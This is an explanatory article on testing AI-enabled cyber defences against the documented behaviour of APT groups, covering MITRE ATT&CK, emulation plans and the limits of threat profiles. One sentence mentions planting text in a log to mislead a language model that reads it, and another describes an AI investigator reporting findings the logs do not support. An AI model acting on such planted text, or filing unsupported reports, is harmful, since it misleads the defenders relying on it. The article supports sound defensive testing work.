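# Testing AI-enabled cyber defences against the known behaviour of advanced persistent threat groups

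## What an advanced persistent threat is, and what it means to test a defence against one

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded group of intruders, often working for a state, that chooses specific targets and pursues them over a long period. It breaks into the network of a government, company or other organisation and tries to stay there, usually to steal information and sometimes to prepare for sabotage. Investigators have tracked many of these groups and published descriptions of their methods. Testing a defence against an APT means reproducing some of these methods under controlled conditions and observing what the defence detects and how it responds. A growing number of the defences being tested use machine learning or language models.

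### Who counts as an APT

The usual official definition is the *advanced persistent threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by cyber, physical and deceptive means. The adversary wants to establish and extend footholds in an organisation's systems so that it can extract information or undermine the organisation's work, now or later. It pursues these aims over an extended period and "adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it". This adaptation is important in test design because a recorded or scripted attack cannot reproduce it.

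The term "advanced persistent threat" (APT) began as a euphemism. In The Daily Swig's *Former military intelligence officer introduces idea of ‘network resident threats’*, Richard Bejtlich, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, says that Air Force colonel Greg Rattray invented it because officers could not discuss Chinese intrusions into American systems without straying into classified matters. The CyberWire's *APT (noun)* dates this to 2006, when the government had concluded that it needed help from private companies whose staff held no security clearances. The classified name for the activity was Titan Rain. According to O'Reilly's *Advanced Persistent Threats*, APT referred to one known adversary and was not meant as a generic label.

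The term "advanced persistent threat" became generic. In January 2010, the week Google's dispute with China over a break-in reached the news, *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (Bejtlich, 2010) explained it word by word. "Advanced" means the intruder can use the whole range of methods, from an old public exploit to one it developed itself, and picks whichever the target requires. "Persistent" means it has a mission and superiors to satisfy. It doesn't have to run malicious code all the time, but it keeps enough contact with the target to carry out the mission. "Threat" means organised, funded people, rather than malware with nobody behind it.

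Opportunistic criminals send the same lure to thousands of organisations or scan the internet for a known weakness, then break in wherever they can and move on from the rest. An organisation can defend itself fairly well against them by being slightly harder to break into than others. This helps much less against an intruder who has orders to go after one particular target and will try another method if the first fails.

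The line between APTs and ordinary crime is less clear. Bejtlich left theft of money off his list of APT objectives, and readers objected that criminals, too, are organised and funded and often have formal assignments. A commenter from Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, replied that gangs tend to leave once they have the money, whereas an APT leaves behind a set of compromised machines for later use. That distinction holds up less well now. In the later interview Bejtlich described North Korea turning to online theft for the currency that keeps its regime going, and VentureBeat's *What is an advanced persistent threat (APT)?* counts private criminals among those who carry out APTs. NIST's wording does not mention money. Testers can mostly set motive aside, because the defence has to cope with an intruder that chose its target, has time, and changes its approach, whatever its motive.

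A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes notes by working security analysts, complained that vendors and the media had made "APT" a marketing buzzword, and pointed out that the term describes an adversary, not an activity. Logs record only activity, so a tester has to describe the adversary by the actions it takes.

### One theft at three levels

Security specialists describe an attacker's behaviour at three levels of detail, called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). NIST's *Tactics Techniques and Procedures* defines a tactic as the most general description of behaviour, with a technique giving more detail in the context of a tactic and a procedure giving more detail still in the context of a technique. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, uses the same levels in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*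 describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how".

When an attacker steals stored passwords, the tactic is credential access. The attacker wants working account names and passwords in order to move to other machines while looking like an ordinary employee. One technique for this, described in MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2020), is to search the places where a computer keeps passwords, such as the operating system's own store, a password manager or a cloud service's vault. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, and one sub-technique here targets passwords saved in web browsers.

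A procedure is what one attacker did in one case. For example, MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores: Credentials from Web Browsers* (2020) records that APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence, stole users' saved Chrome passwords during the SolarWinds compromise, a large espionage operation that came to light in 2020. It also lists many procedures used by other groups. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, targeted network administrators' browser data. APT33 used publicly available tools, and the Ajax Security Team used its own malware. The list also includes FIN6, a criminal group.

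So one technique covers many different events, and a defence that catches one of them may miss another. A single event can also fall under several techniques, as in MITRE's example of a credential theft that uses a scripting tool, injects code into another program and reads that program's memory. A tester who picks "credential theft" from the catalogue still has to decide what will happen on the machine.

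### From indicators to behaviour

For a long time defenders worked mainly from indicators. NIST defines an *indicator* as a technical artifact or observable that suggests an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. In everyday use the word refers to simple, exact traces, such as the internet address an attacker connected from or the hash of a malicious file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it. Once one victim finds and publishes a trace, everyone else can block it.

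Attackers can easily replace some of the things defenders detect, such as domain names. David Bianco, an intrusion detection specialist, drew a diagram called the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks what a defender can detect by how much difficulty losing it causes the attacker. He published it on 1 March 2013 and developed it six days later in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). Mandiant had just released a long report on APT1, a Chinese group, and Bianco noticed that defenders were busy with the report's lists of domain names but said little about its appendix on the behaviour of more than forty of the group's tools.

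File hashes are at the bottom, a level Bianco added in 2014. They are the most accurate indicator, since two different files almost never share one, but changing a single bit of a file produces an unrelated hash. Internet addresses come next, and an attacker who uses an anonymising service may change them without noticing. Domain names are slightly more trouble to change, because somebody has to register and host them, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible everywhere. Above these are the distinctive marks that an attacker's software leaves on a network or machine, such as an odd way of identifying itself to a website. Once a defender blocks software that leaves such a mark, the attacker has to work out what gave it away and fix it. Losing a whole tool is a bigger setback, since the group must find or build a replacement and learn to use it.

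The TTPs are at the top. A defender working at this level looks for password theft itself, whichever tool the attacker uses. In the browser case, MITRE advises watching for any program other than the browser that reads the browser's password file. An attacker that is repeatedly detected this way has to learn new ways of working. Bianco argued that if this happens across many of its behaviours, it can either give up or reinvent itself from scratch.

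This argument rests on experience, with no measurements behind it. The pyramid puts all TTPs on one level, yet switching from one procedure to another within the same technique is plainly easier than abandoning the technique. A rule written tightly around APT29's handling of Chrome passwords therefore belongs well below the top, whatever its author calls it. The pyramid also leaves out accuracy. A known bad hash is close to proof, whereas much attacker behaviour looks like administration. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* points out, for instance, that account discovery happens in break-ins and also whenever a technician checks who has access to what. (The article is by an engineering director at Cribl, a vendor, and argues for detection based on sequences of behaviour.) MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built on Bianco's model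 since 2023, and the full title of Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, gives the goal as detection that is both "robust" and "accurate".

AI has made the lower levels even weaker. Code-generating tools quickly produce new variants of a malicious program, so a published hash may be out of date before anyone acts on it. Indicator lists are still useful, according to the TechRadar article, because they block known threats in bulk and help trace an old campaign once it becomes public.

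### What the defence reads, and three kinds of AI-enabled defence

Detecting behaviour takes more data than detecting hashes. Telemetry is the record that machines and networks keep of their own activity, such as which program started, which file it opened, and which account logged in and from where. A defence can work only with the telemetry that reaches it. If a laptop keeps no record of which programs open the browser's password file, no model can detect the theft of those passwords from that laptop's logs. An alert is a message that marks some of the recorded activity as suspicious, for a person or another program to follow up. A log may contain the line that shows the theft even though no alert flags it.

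AI is used at different points along this path. A learned detector is a statistical model fitted to past telemetry. Some developers train it on examples labelled as attack or normal, while others train it on normal activity alone, so that it flags whatever departs from the pattern. Either way, it scores an event or a stretch of events and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. It can fail by missing the attack or by raising so many alerts that nobody reads them.

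An AI investigator is a language-model agent, a program that uses the kind of model behind chatbots to search logs. It starts from an alert or an analyst's question, uses the results of each search to choose the next, and then reports what the attacker did. The worrying failure here is a coherent report that the logs do not support, because someone has to retrace the whole investigation to discover the error.

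An AI defender can also act on the network, for instance by changing stolen credentials or isolating a machine, so its mistakes have consequences that a wrong report does not. Isolating the wrong server can stop the work the defence is meant to protect, and isolating a compromised one too early alerts the intruder.

### Replay, scripted emulation and a live attacker

The cheapest test is to replay recorded data. A tester carries out an attack once, keeps the telemetry, and can then run any number of defences on it. Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, tests its own detection rules this way. Its *Atomic Red Team* dataset holds Windows logs of one credential-theft technique, generated with an open-source collection of small attack simulations, and Splunk lists the rules it tests on those logs alongside the dataset.

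Replaying recorded telemetry gives every defence the same evidence, so any difference in results comes from the defences. Replay suits learned detectors and AI investigators, which only read the data. But the telemetry is already fixed, so replay cannot show whether a particular organisation's machines would have logged the theft. It also cannot test an AI defender's actions, because the recording does not change when the defender isolates a machine. Public recordings carry a further risk for any defence built on a language model, because the model may have been trained on the data or a write-up of it.

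In scripted adversary emulation, operators or a program attack live machines by working through a fixed sequence of steps that follows the documented behaviour of a particular group. To do this safely, they usually work in a cyber range, which NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes as an interactive, simulated version of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. A range may combine real hardware with virtual machines, and it can supply web pages, email and background traffic that help conceal the attack.

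Emulation tests the whole path from the sensor on the machine to the alert on the analyst's screen, and it exposes gaps in telemetry that replay hides. However, a scripted emulation can't adapt when the defence disrupts the attack. If an AI defender resets the stolen password at the third step, a real group would look for another account, but the script doesn't include that step. Either the run ends there, or the organisers restore the access and continue. A vendor that knows the script's procedures beforehand can also prepare for exactly those.

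The remaining option is a live attacker that adapts, trying another route when one fails. This can be a team of human testers or an AI attacker, which is a language-model agent that carries out intrusion steps itself. Only this test covers the part of NIST's definition about adapting to resistance. It is also the only one that can check Bianco's claim about the effort a defence forces on an attacker, since that effort shows in what the attacker has to do next. But the tester gives up control. Two runs may take different routes, so one defence can look better than another only because it faced an easier route. The attacker may also drift away from the behaviour of the group it is meant to imitate. If it fails, that is weak evidence of how a more capable intruder would have fared.

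An intruder's patience is hard to reproduce in any of these tests. The persistent intruder Bejtlich described does not run code constantly and may do almost nothing for weeks, whereas most tests have to finish in hours or days. Account discovery, then credential theft, then movement to another machine form a pattern when they happen within a short window. According to a TechRadar article, the same steps do not form the same pattern when they are spread over several days of routine work. A detector that uses timing may therefore catch the imitation more easily than the real group.

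## How the behaviour of named groups is catalogued

Testers seldom see a group's intrusions first-hand, so they rely on a written record of its behaviour, usually ATT&CK. This catalogue grew out of similar tests. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a research project that MITRE set up in 2010 on part of its own corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them. The teams needed a shared vocabulary for attackers' actions. MITRE wrote the first version of ATT&CK, which covered only Windows, in September 2013 and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

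Many more people now use ATT&CK to write threat reports, compare products and plan defences. Strom and colleagues warn that it documents known behaviour and isn't a checklist to complete. Each entry summarises intrusions that different investigators described for different reasons, and few of those investigators had testing in mind.

### The parts of ATT&CK and their links

ATT&CK has three domains. Enterprise covers office networks and cloud services, Mobile covers phones, and ICS covers industrial control systems. Each domain has a table whose columns are tactics, with the techniques that serve each tactic listed below it. A technique can appear under several tactics. For instance, scheduling a task can keep an intruder on a machine, and some ways of doing it also give the intruder higher privileges. A sub-technique belongs to only one technique, and its number begins with that technique's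 number. Stealing passwords from web browsers, for example, is T1555.003, a sub-technique of T1555, Credentials from Password Stores.

The current version of MITRE ATT&CK is 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026 and followed with a patch, 20.1. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns in the Enterprise domain. Two years earlier, *Updates* (2024) listed 203 techniques, 159 groups and 34 campaigns in the same domain for version 16.

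MITRE ATT&CK describes particular attackers in its entries on groups, campaigns and software. A group is a named set of intruders, usually an APT, though MITRE includes some criminal gangs. A campaign is a set of intrusions with a first and a last date, such as the SolarWinds compromise. Software covers malware and ordinary tools that attackers have used, including small utilities that come with Windows. When MITRE links a group to a technique, it writes a short sentence about what the group did and cites the published source. These linked techniques make up the group's profile.

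ATT&CK attaches its detection advice to techniques rather than groups, so a tester emulating APT29 gets the same advice on browser passwords as one emulating the criminal group FIN6. Version 18, released in October 2025, introduced detection strategies, which set out a general approach, and analytics, which give the detection logic for one platform (ThaiCERT, *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection*, 2025). Version 20 has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for the 706 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques.

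The catalogue also doesn't record the order of events. MITRE explains that tactics are unordered and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, so a group's profile lists techniques but can't serve as a script. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense records sequences in a separate format called Attack Flow, which *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) calls a language for describing how attackers combine and order techniques.

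### From an incident report to a line in a profile

On 18 August 2022 Douglas Bienstock of Mandiant published *You Can't Audit Me*, an article about APT29's continued attacks on Microsoft 365, a cloud office suite. In a one-sentence summary of one finding, MITRE wrote that the group "disabled Purview Audit on targeted accounts" before stealing email. Purview Audit logs activity in Microsoft 365 accounts, so disabling it removes the telemetry a defender would need.

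The next step was to choose a technique. Switching off a log disables a defence, and this log is in the cloud, so the sentence is now listed under the sub-technique Disable or Modify Cloud Log, T1685.002. The number, the sentence and a reference to Bienstock's article form one row in the table of techniques in MITRE's *APT29* (2017), a page that MITRE has kept revising.

MITRE lists the theft of the email on a separate line, under Remote Email Collection, and cites the same article among its sources. It cites the article on eleven lines in all, for behaviour ranging from password guessing to the use of residential internet connections as cover. Only the wording of the sentence shows that the group switched off the log before stealing the email, so a program that reads only technique numbers misses the order. The sentence also omits how the group switched off the log and which privileges it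 needed, and a tester has to supply those details before anything can run.

Analysts assign a sub-technique if a report is specific enough and the parent technique otherwise, but Strom and colleagues say that the same procedure should not go under both. An entry at the parent level may therefore mean only that the report was vague. MITRE's list for the SolarWinds campaign includes Account Discovery as a whole, but the table on APT29's page has only two of its sub-techniques. A tester who copies the table therefore gets a slightly different set of techniques for APT29 from one who starts with the campaign.

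### Techniques that come with a group's software

A group can carry out a technique itself or use software that does it. MITRE links APT29 to 49 pieces of software, each with its own list of techniques, and some well-known behaviour is part of the group's profile only through those lists. One example is reading the memory of LSASS, a Windows process that holds the credentials of logged-in users, which is a common way to steal them. The table of APT29's own techniques does not include this sub-technique. It appears only in the lists for five of the linked programs, including Mimikatz, a public credential-theft tool, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial package for testing networks by attacking them.

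Cobalt Strike's list has more than seventy techniques, including recording keystrokes and capturing the screen. APT29 has used Cobalt Strike, but that doesn't mean the group has used every function. It is safer to assume that a group has used every function of malware it wrote itself, because somebody in the group presumably wanted each one.

Testers have to decide whether to count these techniques. If they count them all, the profile fills up with a commercial product's capabilities. If they leave them out, they lose the reading of LSASS memory, which may well be what APT29 wanted Mimikatz for. Either choice is defensible, but testers who choose differently are using different profiles of "APT29", and their results aren't comparable until both state which profile they used.

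### What the record leaves out

ATT&CK is based mainly on public reports. Strom and colleagues also use conference talks, blogs, social media and malware samples, along with techniques that security researchers developed and attackers seem likely to adopt. They acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. An investigator also has to notice a technique before it can enter a group's profile, so a test built on the profile leans towards behaviour that at least one defender could already detect. This limits tests of detection, because the best-hidden behaviour is the most likely to be missing from the profile.

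The catalogue also leaves out parts of published reports. A 2022 report on phishing by APT29, from Google Cloud, which now includes Mandiant, says that in February of that year the group stopped using BEATDROP, a program that fetched its main tool through an outside cloud service. It moved to a simpler program that relied on infrastructure the group had taken over. MITRE cites the report on only one line, about forged certificates, and doesn't include BEATDROP among the 49 pieces of software it lists.

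Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) measured this kind of loss in *From IOCs to Group Profiles* by searching for technique numbers in the 920 reports that ATT&CK version 15.1 cited for its groups. Only 122 reports, covering 63 groups, contained any. Those reports named 470 different techniques, more than the 451 that MITRE had linked to all 152 groups. The search missed every technique that a report described without giving its number.

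ATT&CK's coverage of groups is very uneven. In version 15.1, released in April 2024, the average profile had 23 techniques, but half the groups had 14 or fewer and a quarter had seven or fewer. North Korea's Lazarus Group had 92, and four groups had none. Malpedia, another open catalogue, covered 800 groups and drew on nearly seventeen times as many report URLs as ATT&CK. A short ATT&CK profile may mean that a group uses few methods or that few people have written about it, and the profile does not show which.

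Profiles also don't show how often a group uses a technique. MITRE publishes them as data files too, and in the *C0024 enterprise layer*, the file for the SolarWinds campaign, each line has a technique number, a sentence, its citations and a score of 1. The score marks only that the technique occurred, so a technique used once looks the same as one used against every victim. Counting the citations on each line doesn't help, because several firms may have written about the same break-in. Sundar announced a project for 2026 to rank techniques, partly by their prevalence in vendors' public reports. The ranking will help with priorities across all attackers, but it will depend on what vendors choose to publish.

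Profiles also accumulate entries over the years. APT29 has been active since at least 2008, and its profile draws on 57 references. One entry, from a 2016 talk, covers the misuse of a Windows accessibility feature to get into a machine without logging in. Another, from a February 2024 government advisory, covers the use of stolen tokens to get into cloud accounts without a password. Both are in the same table, and only the references show that they are years apart. A tester who treats the whole table as current behaviour will emulate a mix of techniques that the group probably never used together.

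Campaigns help here because they have dates, but APT29 has only two, Operation Ghost and the SolarWinds compromise, and the later one ended in January 2021. MITRE last modified APT29's page on 31 July 2026, but the newest dated source on it is that advisory from 2024, so the modification date does not show how current the record is.

### One group under many names

Security firms name the groups they track, and each firm uses the intrusions it has seen to decide which activity belongs to which group. MITRE collects overlapping names under one entry as "associated names". These may refer to the same group or a similar one, so they aren't exact synonyms. APT29 has 14 associated names, and MITRE (2017) lists 15 for APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence. Reports have used one of those 15, "Sednit", for both the group and its malware.

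Some names differ only because a company relabelled the group. Three of APT29's names come from Microsoft, which used YTTRIUM in 2018, NOBELIUM in 2021 and, after it changed its naming system, Midnight Blizzard. Other names reflect disagreement about which activity belongs to the same group. Secureworks uses two names, IRON HEMLOCK and IRON RITUAL, for activity that MITRE treats as one group. MITRE cites IRON HEMLOCK mostly alongside the older malware and IRON RITUAL alongside the SolarWinds tools. A tester who followed Secureworks would have two profiles to emulate, each shorter and more coherent than MITRE's.

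The techniques catalogued for a group can depend on which intrusions analysts attribute to it. In May 2022 Mandiant reported on intruders it called UNC3524, and MITRE now lists that name under APT29. Two entries in MITRE's table of APT29 techniques, both about taking credentials from the Windows registry, cite only the UNC3524 report. If MITRE had kept the two groups separate, APT29's table would not include those entries, although some of APT29's software can do the same thing.

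Profiles also change as names accumulate. ATT&CK Evaluations' *APT29 Intelligence Summary*, from the programme that uses ATT&CK to test security products, lists only four associated names for the group and dates its latest possible successes to 2020. A test based on that material would emulate an earlier and narrower APT29. VOID MANTICORE, a newer group, is also difficult to catalogue because its members use several names in public. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Groups : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes it as working for Iran's intelligence ministry and calling itself Karma in operations against Israeli organisations and, more recently, Handala Hack.

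### Whether a profile can identify a group

Profiles meant to represent particular attackers should differ from one another. Saha and colleagues compared them in two ways, and the results at first seem to conflict.

Of the 152 groups, 52 (34 per cent) used at least one technique that no other group used. Many of the other techniques were common. For example, 79 groups got a victim to open a malicious file, and 72 sent an email with a malicious attachment. Seventeen techniques each appeared in at least a quarter of all profiles. Software was more distinctive, with 73 per cent of ATT&CK's groups having some that MITRE linked to no other group. In Malpedia, which includes many thinly documented groups, the figure was 24 per cent. Even after the researchers combined both catalogues and added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from the reports, only 36 per cent of 807 groups had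 any software, technique or vulnerability not shared with another group.

The second comparison used the Jaccard index, which is the number of techniques two groups share divided by the number that either of them has. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical profiles. The average over all pairs was 0.07, and only 12 pairs reached 0.4, so most profiles look very different. Saha and colleagues suggest that combinations of techniques might distinguish groups that have no unique technique.

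Missing data could produce much the same result. Suppose two groups used the same 100 techniques, and published reports recorded a random 20 for each. On average, the two profiles would share four of the 36 techniques listed in either, for a Jaccard index of about 0.11. Real reporting isn't random, so the example isn't evidence about actual groups. But a low index alone can't show that groups behave differently, because the records may be incomplete, a possibility the researchers also raise.

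High scores can mislead too. TA459 and APT12 had five techniques each and shared three, giving an index of 0.43, one of the highest in the catalogue. But all three were common techniques, such as sending a malicious attachment and relying on the victim to open it. A technique may also appear unique to one group only because of how attacks were reported. APT28 was the only group linked to flooding a network until it stops working, but Saha and colleagues doubt that the technique is exclusive to it. They find APT12's unusual way of calculating which address and port to contact more convincing as a habit particular to one group.

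The researchers also count 388 techniques, out of 839 across all three domains, that MITRE had not linked to any group, and treat this as a sign that the group profiles are incomplete. Part of the gap, however, exists because MITRE accepts some techniques from offensive research and accounts of unpublished incidents, so a technique can enter the catalogue without a named group.

Because many groups use the same techniques, Strom and colleagues at MITRE advise against attributing an intrusion on the basis of techniques alone. Shared techniques also make it hard to imitate one group in a test. An imitator that sends an attachment, runs a Windows script and downloads another tool is using techniques listed in the profiles of APT29 and dozens of other groups. To imitate APT29 in particular, it would have to reproduce rarer techniques or specific procedures, which the catalogue describes in the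 least detail.

### What a new version does to an old test

MITRE releases a major version of ATT&CK about twice a year, and a release can change what existing labels mean. Version 19, published on 28 April 2026, did this on an unusual scale. Until then, a tactic called Defense Evasion covered everything an attacker does to avoid defences. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes how version 19 split this tactic into Stealth, for staying out of sight, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or breaking defences.

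Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, written for customers of its security software, explains how the numbers changed. The technique Impair Defenses (T1562) no longer exists, because MITRE merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). The remaining sub-techniques have new numbers. The tactic number TA0005, formerly Defense Evasion, now refers to Stealth, and Defense Impairment has a new number, TA0112. Some Defense Evasion techniques moved to other tactics, including Execution and Lateral Movement.

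In a test recorded in 2025, the answer key for an attacker switching off a cloud log is a sub-technique of T1562. If an AI investigator reads the recording now and correctly reports the current number, T1685.002, a program that compares the two numbers will mark the answer wrong. The reverse can happen when the answer key is new and the language model learned ATT&CK mostly from older text. In both cases the comparison is at fault, because the investigator recognised the behaviour.

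Changes to MITRE's catalogue can also change a defence's score, even if the defence stays the same. Suppose a test has ten techniques, and a product detects all but two T1562 sub-techniques that MITRE has since merged. Under the old labels it scores 80 per cent. Under the new ones the two misses count as one, so it detects eight out of nine, or 89 per cent.

The reused tactic number is more dangerous because programs will not raise an error. In Elastic's software, each alert keeps the labels it was created with, so a search for TA0005 can return old Defense Evasion alerts together with new Stealth ones. A chart of detections by tactic could show a fall in TA0005 after the changeover only because alerts about disabled defences are now labelled with a different tactic.

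A conversion table solves part of this. MITRE calls an object revoked when another object replaces it, and deprecated when it is retired without a replacement. A revoked sub-technique with a single successor is easy to translate. The old tactic is harder to translate because somebody has to decide whether each behaviour was hiding or doing damage, and Elastic tells customers to do this rule by rule. Converting new labels back to old ones may be impossible where MITRE has merged several old labels into one. Retired entries can also return, as a Mobile technique last seen in version 11 did in version 20.

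Labels in published research can also go out of date when MITRE revises ATT&CK. Saha and colleagues list T1562.003, tampering with the log of typed commands, as unique to the North Korean group APT38, but MITRE has since revoked that number. Testers can address this by publishing the ATT&CK version with every label and score, and by keeping the original description of each action so that others can relabel it. MITRE keeps its earlier releases, so readers can check an old result against the version used in the test.

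### ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems

MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on systems that contain AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. ATLAS looks like ATT&CK but is based on different evidence. It rates each technique's maturity as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration against a realistic system, and "realized" if an actual attacker has used it in an incident.

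An ATLAS technique may never have been used outside a laboratory, and ATLAS has no entries for groups, so it has no profile of APT29. ATLAS and ATT&CK also cover different targets. Stealing passwords from an office network belongs in ATT&CK, even if an AI defender protects the network, while planting text in a log to mislead the language model that reads it is an attack on the AI system and belongs in ATLAS. Using AI to attack an ordinary network also belongs in ATT&CK, which added techniques for this in version 20.

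## Turning a group's record into a test that can be run

To turn a line in a group's profile into a test step, someone has to choose a machine, a tool and a place for it among the other steps. Adversary emulation is the procedure for making these choices while staying close to what investigators have documented about one group. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) collects finished tests of this kind, called emulation plans. For each plan, researchers work out what the group does, how it does it and at what stage of a break-in. The Center accepts a step if it produces the telemetry that the real behaviour would, even if it isn't an exact copy.

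ATT&CK mostly covers what a group does, so the tester has to find or make up the order of the steps, the conditions each step needs, the pace, the exact procedure, the configuration of the target network and the attempts that failed.

### Choosing a group and reading about it

Testers usually start by looking for a group likely to attack the organisation they are defending. A hotel chain might choose FIN7, a criminal group that has mainly attacked American shops, restaurants and hotels, while a defence company in Japan has more reason to choose menuPass, whose targets match Chinese state interests. But a relevant group may be poorly documented. The Center's members considered more than relevance when they chose to build a plan for OceanLotus, a group aligned with Vietnamese interests. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, the group's attacks were distinctive, used enough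 clearly defined techniques and had a large body of public reporting behind them.

If a tester picks a well-documented group that has no interest in the organisation, the test will probably run smoothly, and nothing in it will reveal the mistake. It is easier to spot beforehand: if half the steps need a type of mail server that the organisation retired years ago, for instance, either the group is a poor match or its record is too old. An organisation with no obvious enemy can test against a behaviour instead of a group. The Center's library has twelve "micro" plans for behaviour that many groups share, such as clearing logs or planting a web shell, a script on a web server that lets an intruder run commands there.

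The tester then collects reports, either on one intrusion or on the group as a whole. Reports on one intrusion give a coherent but incomplete account. Combining reports on many intrusions fills the gaps, but the resulting sequence may never have happened. ATT&CK Evaluations' APT29 plan draws on 16 public sources and an open call for contributions. Its first scenario combines behaviour from five malware families, according to ATT&CK Evaluations' *APT29 Operations Flow*.

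The next step, extraction, is to write down each action the group took. Copying MITRE's one-sentence summaries is quick and consistent. Going back to the original reports takes longer but recovers details the summaries omit, such as which account the intruder used. Testers can add a technique the group never used or miss one it did. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes both mistakes, made by a language model that read reports for AURORA, the paper's automated emulation system. One report described how a ransomware gang talked to its victims, and the model mistook this for the channel through which intruders control infected machines. Another described intruders posing as IT staff to obtain passwords. The model listed the impersonation but missed that the intruders were also gathering information about employees.

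Keeping the source sentence beside each step helps a reviewer spot invented techniques, because the sentence won't support them. A missed technique is harder to catch, because the test runs normally without it.

### Putting the steps in order

A precondition is something that must be true before a step can work, and an effect is something the step makes true. Wang and colleagues give the example of stealing credentials from LSASS memory. A typical ATT&CK procedure records that attackers did this with Mimikatz, but not that they need administrator rights first or that they have usable credentials afterwards. A tester needs both facts to know which steps can come before and after.

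The order of steps in a test comes partly from reports on the group and partly from necessity, because some steps depend on earlier ones. ATT&CK Evaluations arranged APT29's techniques in a logical sequence that commonly occurs across the group's operations. In its *Scenario 1*, each objective makes the next one possible, although a team with less time can begin partway through. Designers fill gaps in the reports with estimates. The *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (2018), which covers a Chinese group, does this openly, using best estimates based on the experience of MITRE's staff.

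Software can also suggest techniques missing from a group's record. Sundar describes the Technique Inference Engine, a model trained on threat reports that proposes likely techniques from those already known, and plans to build it into the Center's Attack Flow tool. Its proposals should be plausible, but they will probably lean towards techniques that many groups use, which makes a thinly documented group look more like the others.

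A missing precondition often makes a step fail. The more awkward case is a step that succeeds but doesn't give the attacker what the next step needs. MITRE's FIN7 emulation treats stealing password hashes from a Windows account store as a way to gain higher privileges. Wang and colleagues point out that the theft doesn't confer any privileges by itself, because the attacker still has to crack or use the hashes. If the operator supplies administrator access for the next step without saying so, the run continues with a gap in the attack chain that is visible only in the defence's logs.

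Defences that connect events need a test whose steps touch the same files, accounts and programs. Compressing files is ordinary office work, but it becomes suspicious when someone has just gathered those files and then sends the archive out of the network. If the test's steps are unconnected, these defences lose that evidence. A detector that looks at single events loses little, so the test may rank it above a better detector.

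### Choosing procedures and building the target

Most techniques allow several procedures. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* describes how its team listed alternative ways of producing the same behaviour, so that operators had some choice while staying within a group's known methods. Running the group's own malware would be the most faithful option, but it is risky, and malware that depends on the group's servers may no longer work. Testers can also reproduce the malware's behaviour in safe code, or use a public tool that does something similar.

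A public tool leaves its own traces, so a test that uses one may show only that the product recognises the tool. For example, a product may detect credential theft carried out with Mimikatz but miss it when the group uses a private program that the product has never seen. The simplest check is to repeat the step with a second procedure.

Designers have to decide most of the target network's setup themselves, because the catalogue describes attackers and contains little about how victims set up their machines. A copy of the organisation's own network gives the most relevant results, but some of the group's steps may fail there because the network lacks the weaknesses they need. A purpose-built range can include all of those weaknesses so that the attack runs, but this leaves open whether it would have worked anywhere else. If designers have to add weaknesses at most steps, the test shows little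 about the organisation's exposure, though it can still be used to assess detection.

The test also needs attacker infrastructure. ATT&CK Evaluations' *Scenario Infrastructure*, for a plan based on the Iranian group OilRig, aims to reproduce the general structure of what investigators reported. A team that cares less about fidelity may use one server to send the phishing email, deliver the malware and receive the stolen data. That saves work, but it lets a defence link the whole intrusion through one address.

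Test designers decide almost all of the timing. The APT29 scenario starts with a quick theft and switches to stealthier tools once the attacker realises that the victim is valuable. Few automated tests vary their pace that much. AURORA's chains average about 50 steps and take 9.3 minutes to run, or one step every eleven seconds. A detector that uses timing would probably catch them easily.

The record also contains few failures, because investigators mostly describe what worked. Real intruders guess wrong passwords, look for files that don't exist and try machines they can't reach, which leaves traces a defender can use. When the test team rehearses the attack, it also removes every step that fails. Designers can put failures back, for instance by having the operator try two accounts before the one that works, but they have to guess how often the group makes mistakes.

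### Expected evidence, rehearsal and reset

Before the run, the tester writes down what each step should leave in the logs and on which machine. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense did this for OceanLotus. Its *Published Projects* page describes a plan that starts on a Mac, ends on a Linux machine and specifies the defensive telemetry. Without such a list, a tester can't tell whether the product missed the evidence or the machine never recorded it.

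The expected evidence can be an exact log entry or a description of behaviour. A program can check for an exact entry, but the check fails when another product records the same event in different words. A description such as "a program other than the browser read the browser's password file" works across products, but a person has to judge whether the logs match it.

A first rehearsal with the defences switched off shows whether each step does what it should. The team has to check each step's effect directly, because a command can finish without an error and achieve nothing. A second rehearsal with telemetry on shows whether the expected evidence appears.

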